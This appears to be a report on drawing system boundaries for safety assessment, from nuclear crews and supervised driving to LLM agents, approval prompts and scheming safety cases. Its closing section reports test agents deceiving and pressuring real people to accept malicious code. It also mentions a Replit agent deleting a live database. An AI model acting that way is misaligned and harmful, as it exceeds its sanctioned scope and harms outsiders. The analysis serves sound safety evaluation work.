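In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept their sceptical conclusion. The first objection still seems strong. Crews that cope well with a stuck valve while the procedure system is working may cope badly when the system itself recommends a wrong step. An assessor needs to test both situations and record exactly what failed in each test. The number of crews also matters, because even if all eight crews in a test recover, the true recovery rate could be as low as 69%.

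The other nuclear studies are mixed too. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient without worsening performance after failures. But the participants were mostly engineers who worked alone, although a summary table in the same presentation lists them as licensed operators. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. The researchers picked out 17 occasions when the operators had probably lost track of the situation. After experts examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred.

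The laboratory evidence is a good reason to suspect a problem, but it is unclear how large it is for trained crews. An assessor doesn't have to settle the dispute, because neither side's results include a recovery rate for a particular design.

### Drivers who supervise a car

The evidence on drivers is more consistent. Vasta and Biondi combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared manual driving with supervising a car at SAE level 2. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads. Mental workload did not differ significantly, but drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when the automation was on. A company that tested only workload would therefore probably miss this change in behaviour.

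Vasta and Biondi's result shows that a takeover test would be too easy if participants watched the road throughout. Because Vasta and Biondi left out studies that looked only at takeovers, their result does not show how quickly drivers respond when they have to take over.

Some individual studies also show why the test should be long. In a one-hour simulator study by Zhang and colleagues (2021), drivers' overall response times on the detection task were about the same with and without automation, but after 40 minutes they responded more slowly with it. Miller and Boyle (2019) found that glances away from the road became longer towards the end of a drive with automation, but not in manual driving. However, drivers using automation responded faster as time went on in a study on real roads by McDonnell and colleagues (2023). How these measures change over time may depend on the car, the road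 and the driver, so it is safer to test for the length of a real journey than to correct the results of a 10-minute test.

A test that uses only newcomers could miss problems that get worse with experience. In two of the road studies, drivers who were already familiar with SAE level 2 automation spent more time on other tasks when it was on.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was on its second loop of a test route. It approached at 45 mph and detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but it never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

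By the time the software determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what Uber had designed the car's braking to handle. The design did not allow emergency braking to soften the impact and relied on the operator in the driver's seat instead. The operator had been looking down towards a phone, looked up about one second before the impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. A car at 39 mph travels about 35 centimetres in 0.02 seconds.

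The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively, and lacking adequate measures against complacency, the tendency to check automation less when it usually works.

Uber had made the operator's job harder in two ways. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one less than five months before the crash, while General Motors' Cruise still used two. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. One person now had to catch the unfinished software's mistakes, with nobody else to notice a lapse in attention and less equipment to compensate for it.

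An ordinary test of competence would not have revealed the problem. The NTSB ruled out the operator's licence, experience, knowledge of the system, fatigue and impairment as factors. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber's design therefore depended on operators watching when they had to respond, as well as on their ability to respond.

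An assessor has to measure both how often operators watch the road and how often they avoid a crash when they are watching. Suppose operators who are watching avoid 95% of the crashes the design relies on them to prevent, but they watch only 70% of the time. If operators who are looking away never recover, then overall they avoid about 67% of those crashes (0.95 × 0.70). A test that used only alert operators would give a figure of 95%.

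Uber could have estimated the second number without staging any failures. The car had a camera pointing at the operator, so recordings of ordinary shifts would have shown how often operators looked away and for how long. Uber could then have compared cars carrying one person with cars carrying two. A second person might not have prevented the crash, since two people can each rely on the other to watch, but the comparison would have tested the staffing cut before the company depended on it.

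### Why testing the machine alone can mislead

The participants in most of these studies had some training and a clearly defined task. Pak (2026) notes in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* that nearly a billion people now use generative AI without such training, and that nobody knows whether the lumberjack effect is weaker, stronger or different for them.

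*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026) tested how well untrained people do with such a system. In this trial, 1,298 adults in the UK received descriptions of medical problems, such as a student's sudden, very severe headache. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

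Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models and ran conversations in which another language model played the patient.

| Who did the task | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
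|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients with the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people with the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a language model were worse at naming a relevant condition than people without one, and about as good at choosing what to do. An assessor who tested only the models would have expected almost everyone to name a relevant condition.

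Information was lost at two points in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of them, compared with 95% when they had the full description. One reason is that people left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Then many people whose model had mentioned a relevant condition did not include it in their final answer. The models offered about two possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and people were barely better than chance at picking the right ones.

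The models' inconsistent answers made this harder. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain to a model. One received the correct advice to get emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

Testing the models alone left the patient outside the system boundary. It relied on the assumptions that somebody would pass on every relevant symptom and would recognise the best answer, and both were false. Testing with simulated patients did not solve this, because they did better than real people and their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to real people's scores across the scenarios. Even scores above 80% on medical exam questions sometimes went with results below 20% for real users.

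The models in the trial date from 2024, so the percentages don't apply to current models, which are much more capable. A model that asked better questions could recover many of the missing symptoms. The participants were also acting out a description and were not ill. But the comparison is still needed for more capable models, because the gap between the model and its users could shrink or grow.

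Bean and colleagues cite similar results for professionals. In one study, radiologists assisted by AI read chest X-rays no better than those without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone. In another, doctors with a language model were slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, but the model alone did better than both groups.

People and machines sometimes work well together. In the nuclear experiment, participants did routine work more efficiently with automated procedures than without them, and the airline pilots also benefited. These results are useful to an assessor because the researchers measured people and machine together on the job itself.

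Where possible, a test should measure the person alone, the machine alone, and both together. If the pair does worse than the machine alone, the interface may be losing information or people may be rejecting good advice. The person may still be needed for cases the test left out, since the machine's score may come from tidy cases with complete information.

### When to redraw the boundary and test again

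A test result applies to the design, the people and the conditions in the test. Five kinds of change can make it out of date.

| Change | What may no longer be true | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | People know how the automation behaves, and it fails in the ways they have practised | Test the failures that remain, and look for new connections to other equipment |
| Wider operating conditions | People have enough time and can see the problem | Recalculate the deadlines, and add any new organisations the service depends on |
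| Fewer staff | Somebody has time to respond, and somebody else would notice a lapse | Test the smaller team over a full shift |
| More machines per person | Machines rarely need help at the same time | Put all the machines that share a person inside one boundary, and test several problems at once |
| Lost practice | People can still do the task by hand | Test people who have not done it recently, without a refresher first |

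An update can require new tests even if it clearly improves the system, because people tend to watch more reliable automation less closely. After the Tempe crash, for example, Uber told investigators that its new software would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Operators would still have had to catch the new software's other mistakes.

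Giving an operator more machines can make the job disproportionately harder. Suppose each machine needs the operator's attention 10% of the time, independently of the others. When one of four machines fails, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the other three already needs attention. With 10 machines, the chance is 61%. A test in which the operator has nothing else to do would not reveal this problem.

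Loss of practice is easy to overlook because nobody decides to introduce it. One way to measure it is to train a large group together, then test some of them straight away, others after three months and the rest after six. Each test should use different people, because taking it gives them practice and means the next one won't surprise them. If after four or five months the recovery rate falls below the figure in the safety assessment, refresher training every three months would be a reasonable start.

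No company can repeat every test after every small update. A practical rule is to repeat a test when an update affects anything in the written task, such as the display, the deadline, the kind of failure or the person's other duties. Data from normal operation can reveal some of the changes this rule misses. If drivers start looking away for longer, or remote helpers take longer to answer, the assessor should test again even if the design hasn't changed.

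## Setting the boundary for AI agents built on language models

A language model alone takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and runs the commands it writes. A coding agent, for example, can read a company's files, change them, run tests and submit the result. One model can be part of thousands of such systems, so an assessor has to decide which system to assess.

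*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots that share a workspace with people in car factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software. The losses to prevent include injuries to RobotCorp's employees and its customers' employees, and financial damage above $10 million.

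### Four candidate boundaries

| Boundary | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Gemini 2.5 | The tools it can use, the files it can change and what it remembers |
| The configured agent | The model with its scaffold, tools and permissions | Whether anybody notices a bad change |
| The agent with its users and reviewers | Also the engineers who give it tasks and check its code | Who sets the permissions, how much time reviewers have, and what other agents are doing |
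| The deploying organisation | Also managers, security staff, other agents and the process for updating robots | The model's supplier, the customers' workers, and anyone else the agent can reach |

An agent's permissions can matter more than its model. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes how an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, and traces the deletion to settings that let the agent change live data during development work. The same model could not have deleted the live database if it had only had access to a copy. An assessor who studied only the model would have had no reason to check those settings.

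Reviewers belong inside the boundary if the safety of the code depends on them. Suppose RobotCorp has four reviewers who each work eight hours a day, and its agent submits 200 changes a day that each take 15 minutes to review properly. The reviews need 50 hours of work a day, but the reviewers have only 32. An assessor who includes the reviewers will find this shortage. Extending the boundary to their managers adds someone who can hire more reviewers or limit the number of changes.

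Several agents can also cause harm together. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent uses the data in a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. Each agent does something ordinary, but private payroll information leaves the company. Assessing each agent separately could miss this.

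The boundary tests used for the taxi service give sensible results here too. RobotCorp's complete task is to put safe software into robots, which takes engineers, reviewers and an update process as well as the agent, so the organisation is a good starting point for the boundary. A narrower boundary is enough for less consequential work. If an agent drafts emails that its user reads and sends, a boundary around the configured agent and the user probably includes most of what can go wrong.

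### Why results for a model may not carry over to an agent

Developers often test models with questionnaires. In one, the model must imagine it is a babysitter and choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that such answers are poor evidence of what an agent built on the same model will do. Using them as evidence requires assuming "scaffold-generalization", the paper's term for a model's answers matching its behaviour once it has a scaffold.

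They give four reasons to doubt this assumption. One is that an agent receives different inputs from a model answering a questionnaire. The model answering a questionnaire might read that its developer will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then have to answer whether it would. An agent inside the company would see lunch plans, a fire safety policy, an email announcing a new model and a folder of deployment files. None of these would point out that there was a moral choice to make.

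An agent also has far more possible actions than a questionnaire offers, and it can combine many harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence. It adapts to the result of each step, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. The scaffold also changes how the model processes information by prompting it to plan and giving it a memory of earlier events.

In the most relevant studies they cite, models usually refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out as agents. In another study, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. They also cite a scaffold that increased how often one model's solutions to machine learning problems beat the median human's, from 13.6% to 59.1%. This result concerns ability, not willingness to do harm, but a more capable agent can also do more damage.

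Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary, and much of it comes from older models. Their argument is strong against treating a good questionnaire score as proof that an agent is safe, but weaker against using a bad score as a warning, since a model that chooses to endanger the child probably deserves a closer look. Giving many models both a questionnaire and matching agent tasks would show how closely the results agree.

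*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly what a scaffold changes. It contains 1,000 families of tasks, each with four versions that use the same tools and much the same workflow. The first version is plainly harmless and the second is plainly harmful. The third looks risky, but the agent has permission to do it. The fourth looks routine but includes something the agent has no permission to do. A good agent should complete the third and refuse the fourth.

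They tested 14 models in a basic setup with tools, and three widely used kinds of agent software built around two of those models.

| Configuration | Risky-looking authorised tasks completed | Routine-looking unauthorised tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, basic setup | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 28.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw | 36.6% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, basic setup | 55.9% | 83.6% |
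| DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek Harness | 45.6% | 94.3% |

With the same model, OpenClaw completed 8.5 percentage points more of the authorised tasks than Codex. With about 1,000 tasks for each configuration, chance would rarely produce such a large gap. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to OpenClaw's design, which pushes the model to keep using its tools until the task is complete. The differences in safety for GPT-5.5 are small enough to be due to chance.

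The DeepSeek results, which the paper does not discuss, show a larger change in the opposite direction. The agent software lowered the completion rate for authorised tasks by about 10 percentage points, but it cut unsafe results on unauthorised tasks from about 164 in 1,000 to 57. An assessor who had tested only the basic setup would have expected nearly three times as many unsafe results as the agent produced. Since agent software can make a model more or less cautious, no standard correction can convert a model's result into a result for the agent.

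The effect of adding one component depends on the rest of the configuration. Yang and colleagues trained a second model to revise an agent's reasoning before each action. With GPT-5.5, the second model raised completion of the authorised tasks by 29.1 points in the basic setup but by only 13.7 points in OpenClaw.

These experiments used simulated tools and automatic scoring. Human and automatic scores for helpfulness were within one point of each other in 91% of comparisons, but on a scale of 0 to 3 with a pass mark of 2, one point could separate a pass from a failure. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than they look. The experiments also involved no users or reviewers, and the medical trial of language models showed that real users can change a result substantially.

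### How published safety arguments define the system

Barrett and colleagues write that RobotCorp's safety case assures "the configured instance, and not the model". The boundary includes Gemini 2.5 with RobotCorp's scaffold and permissions, the controls on the code Gemini writes, protection for the company's other computer systems, and changes that help the robots cope with harmful code. The environment includes the internet, the law, RobotCorp's corporate functions and the model as Google supplies it.

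Putting the same model on both sides of the boundary is useful because RobotCorp can test and restrict the model in its own setup but cannot change how Google trained it. RobotCorp therefore has to write down its beliefs about the supplied model as interface assumptions and check them. The case lasts three months, and a move from Gemini 2.5 to a new version would require fresh validation before the agent could add code again.

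The team reached this definition only after failing to make a convincing case for using Gemini throughout the company. It then limited the plan to a coding agent for product developers, but widened the system to include the whole software development process, the way the organisation learns from problems, and the robots' surroundings. This gave the team more places to prevent or limit harm. Barrett and colleagues credit the wider definition with making the case feasible, but the team also replaced the decision to deploy the agent with a less critical decision to keep investing in safeguards and evidence.

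A wider boundary can also make a case look stronger than it is, because it lets the company count more safeguards. The team had little evidence that its new safeguards would work. An assessor who includes a safeguard inside the boundary should also consider how often it fails.

RobotCorp could not simply reuse a safety case from the model's developer. Google DeepMind had published one arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. That case concerned use inside Google and relied on Google's oversight of its staff and systems, which customers do not receive with the model. It also covered only severe harm, which reviewers took to mean losses above $1 billion or many casualties. A $50 million accident would fall outside that claim but would be five times RobotCorp's limit.

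*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an earlier review of DeepMind's case by an outside team that also included Barrett. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They found that DeepMind had not published a model of the system it was assuring. They could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its scaffold, long-term memory and tools. It was also unclear to them whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Gmail.

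This finding covers only what DeepMind published, and DeepMind may have a better description it has not released. The reviewers were also unsure whether the case had informed a real decision or was only exploratory research, where a loose definition would matter less. For a real decision, the gap would be serious. For example, tests of a language model without memory would be weak evidence about an agent that remembers months of work at Google.

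Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) draw a much wider boundary in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They study a developer that uses coding agents on its own software and treat the whole company as the system. The hazard they focus on is that people lose the ability to reliably limit, check, reverse or stop changes made by AI in time to prevent serious harm. That ability depends on staff, procedures and company policies as well as on the model.

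This boundary still leaves society outside. The theft of a developer's secrets is a loss to the developer, for instance, while uncontrolled spread of the technology would harm everyone. Carlucci and colleagues accept that their framing appears to understate the stakes, but they think analysing the developer and society together would be too vague to produce useful requirements. A separate, less detailed analysis for society would be a reasonable solution, provided someone carries it out. Carlucci and colleagues built their example from public documents about several developers and expect that other analysts would draw the boundaries differently.

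### Agents that suggest, ask, or act and report

Agents differ in how much they do before a person gets involved. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 4 for software security work and three human roles. An operator performs or approves individual actions. A supervisor sets detailed limits, watches the agent work within them, and can stop it. An accountable owner decides what the system is for, accepts the remaining risk, and answers for the outcome.

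At level 0 on Ghanem's scale, a person does the work. The table lists the interaction principles that seem most important at each of the other four levels.

| What the agent does | Level on Ghanem's scale | Who is involved | Principle to check first | Design response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests an action | 1 | An operator decides and acts | Calibrated trust | Make the suggestion quick to check, for example with a test that would fail if it were wrong |
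| Asks for approval, then acts | 2 | An operator approves each action, and a supervisor decides which actions need approval | Manageable workload | Ask only about actions that matter, and show exactly what would change |
| Acts within agreed limits and reports | 3 | A supervisor watches, can stop the agent and checks a sample of its work | Well-directed attention | Highlight unusual actions and any attempt to go beyond the limits |
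| Acts alone, and may report afterwards | 4 | The accountable owner | Safe handling of failures | Undo mistakes automatically |

Levels are assigned to each action rather than to the agent as a whole. In Ghanem's examples, an agent may sort security alerts at level 4 and block a suspicious connection at level 3 if the block expires automatically. It may change code that checks passwords only at level 2, and people always decide what the software is required to do. The choice of level depends on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone can undo it, how quickly the agent must act, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the agent. Nobody has tested whether these rules lead to safer systems, and each owner has to decide what counts as "high" or "low".

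Ghanem considers the ability to undo an action the most important of these criteria, but whether an action can be undone depends on the system boundary. An engineer can reverse a bad change in seconds if the boundary contains only RobotCorp's code, but if it also contains the robots and the people next to them, the change may already have injured someone. The review of DeepMind's case describes a real example from finance. In 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. Losses exceeded $460 million, and restoring the old software would not have cancelled the trades.

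The scale is also inconsistent about irreversible actions at level 3. Its definition of the level covers only reversible actions, but its rules for assigning levels allow an irreversible action if there is a good independent check and no time for human review. The stricter definition seems safer for code that controls a robot's speed near people.

At level 2, Ghanem wants people to form their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. A reviewer at RobotCorp could read the proposed code first and the agent's explanation afterwards. This takes longer than reading both together, but a fluent explanation can persuade a reviewer to accept code they would otherwise question.

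### How well approval prompts work

User approval is one of the most common safeguards in current agents. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask the user to approve some actions while the agent is working. Sixteen let users restrict what the agent can reach, such as certain folders, and 14 let them write rules for it. No product relied only on a language model to decide whether an action was safe.

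Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that human participation is more reliable than the automated alternatives. The product count shows that companies find approval prompts practical, but companies may also like them because they are easy to build or shift some responsibility to the user. The count does not measure how often users catch a harmful action.

Users probably often miss them. Wang and colleagues report that one coding task can produce dozens of prompts, and they argue that users stop reading them. They compare this with security warnings in web browsers, which they say people dismiss without reading more than 90% of the time. The comparison is plausible, but a developer approving changes to their own project may be more careful than someone trying to open a web page.

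Users are tempted to approve every prompt because careful checking is slow and most of the actions are harmless. If a task produces 40 prompts and each needs 30 seconds to check, checking them all takes 20 minutes. A user who spends three seconds on each finishes in two minutes and almost always gets the same result.

Users can therefore catch more mistakes when they get fewer prompts. In a made-up example, an agent attempts 100 harmful actions over several months. If it asks about everything, its tired users might catch 30. If it asks only about consequential actions, the prompts might cover 90 of the 100, and users who read more carefully might catch 80% of those, or 72. The second design is better as long as users catch more than a third of the harmful actions it asks about. Horvitz's threshold can help designers choose which actions the agent should ask about, if they know how accurately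 people answer.

Many products also offer an "always allow" button, which reduces the number of prompts but permanently widens what the agent may do. Wang and colleagues note that permissions grow this way, with no systematic method for reducing them. Each click changes the configured agent, so after a few weeks the agent in use may no longer be the one somebody assessed. Making such permissions expire at the end of a task would help.

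A company can measure how well approval works by occasionally mixing a request to approve a simulated harmful action in with the real requests and counting how many users reject it. The company should tell users that it runs these checks, but not when.

### A test that reached people outside it

A test of an agent is a system with a boundary. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing whether agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

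Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly to let them download tools, so they did not break out of the test environment. To measure the models' full abilities, AISI had also switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse. The simulated network was the intended target, but the internet connection also brought anyone the agents could contact into the test. Several of the test's assumptions, some of them only implied, proved false.

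| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Agents would use the internet only to help with the challenge on the simulated network | Some agents contacted and tried to deceive real people |
| Safety training made it unnecessary to forbid such actions | Mythos 5 took them in several runs |
| The instructions made clear that the challenge had a permitted solution | In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it did not |
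| Each run was separate | One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used |
| General security monitoring was enough | It raised the alarm on July 28, but the behaviour had begun on July 25 |

Some agents behaved this way even when they had the information they needed to solve the challenge properly, so correcting the instructions would not have been enough. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, but the runs were linked. If one run helped to cause another, this rate is not a reliable estimate of how often a single isolated agent would take such actions.

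AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm. Until then, people outside the test were an important safeguard. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who became suspicious opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Much like the firefighters who had to move stalled taxis in San Francisco, these people had not agreed to take part, and AISI had not told them what to look for.

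AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour. It had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not reassess this quickly enough as models became more capable. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test. AISI also stresses that the test conditions differ from how the public uses these models and that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

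Anthropic first said that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's later account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), notes that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic also judged the model's behaviour severe. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the company said that failures in both security controls and model behaviour had contributed to the incident.

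One possible defence of the model is that it thought the people were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the test with simulated targets. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. This supports the argument against questionnaires, since the model could correctly answer a question about harm and still cause the harm as an agent.

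Better models have reduced the problem but not removed it. eWeek reports that in Anthropic's later simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for an earlier version. These simulations were probably much harder than ordinary use, but they are a good reason not to let a test's safety depend on the model. AISI (2026) draws the same conclusion in its follow-up, writing that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

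Anthropic had reported three incidents of its own a few days before AISI's report. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes these from AISI's case because the internet access was a mistake. According to Anthropic, the instructions stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. AISI knew about its internet connection but underestimated what agents would do with it, whereas in Anthropic's incidents the boundary in the test plan did not match the actual network.

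An assessor can guard against both mistakes by replacing the assumption that "the agent will stay within the exercise" with one that an engineer can check, such as "the test computers can reach only these five download sites, whatever the agent tries". Before the test begins, an engineer should check it by trying to reach a site that is not on the list.
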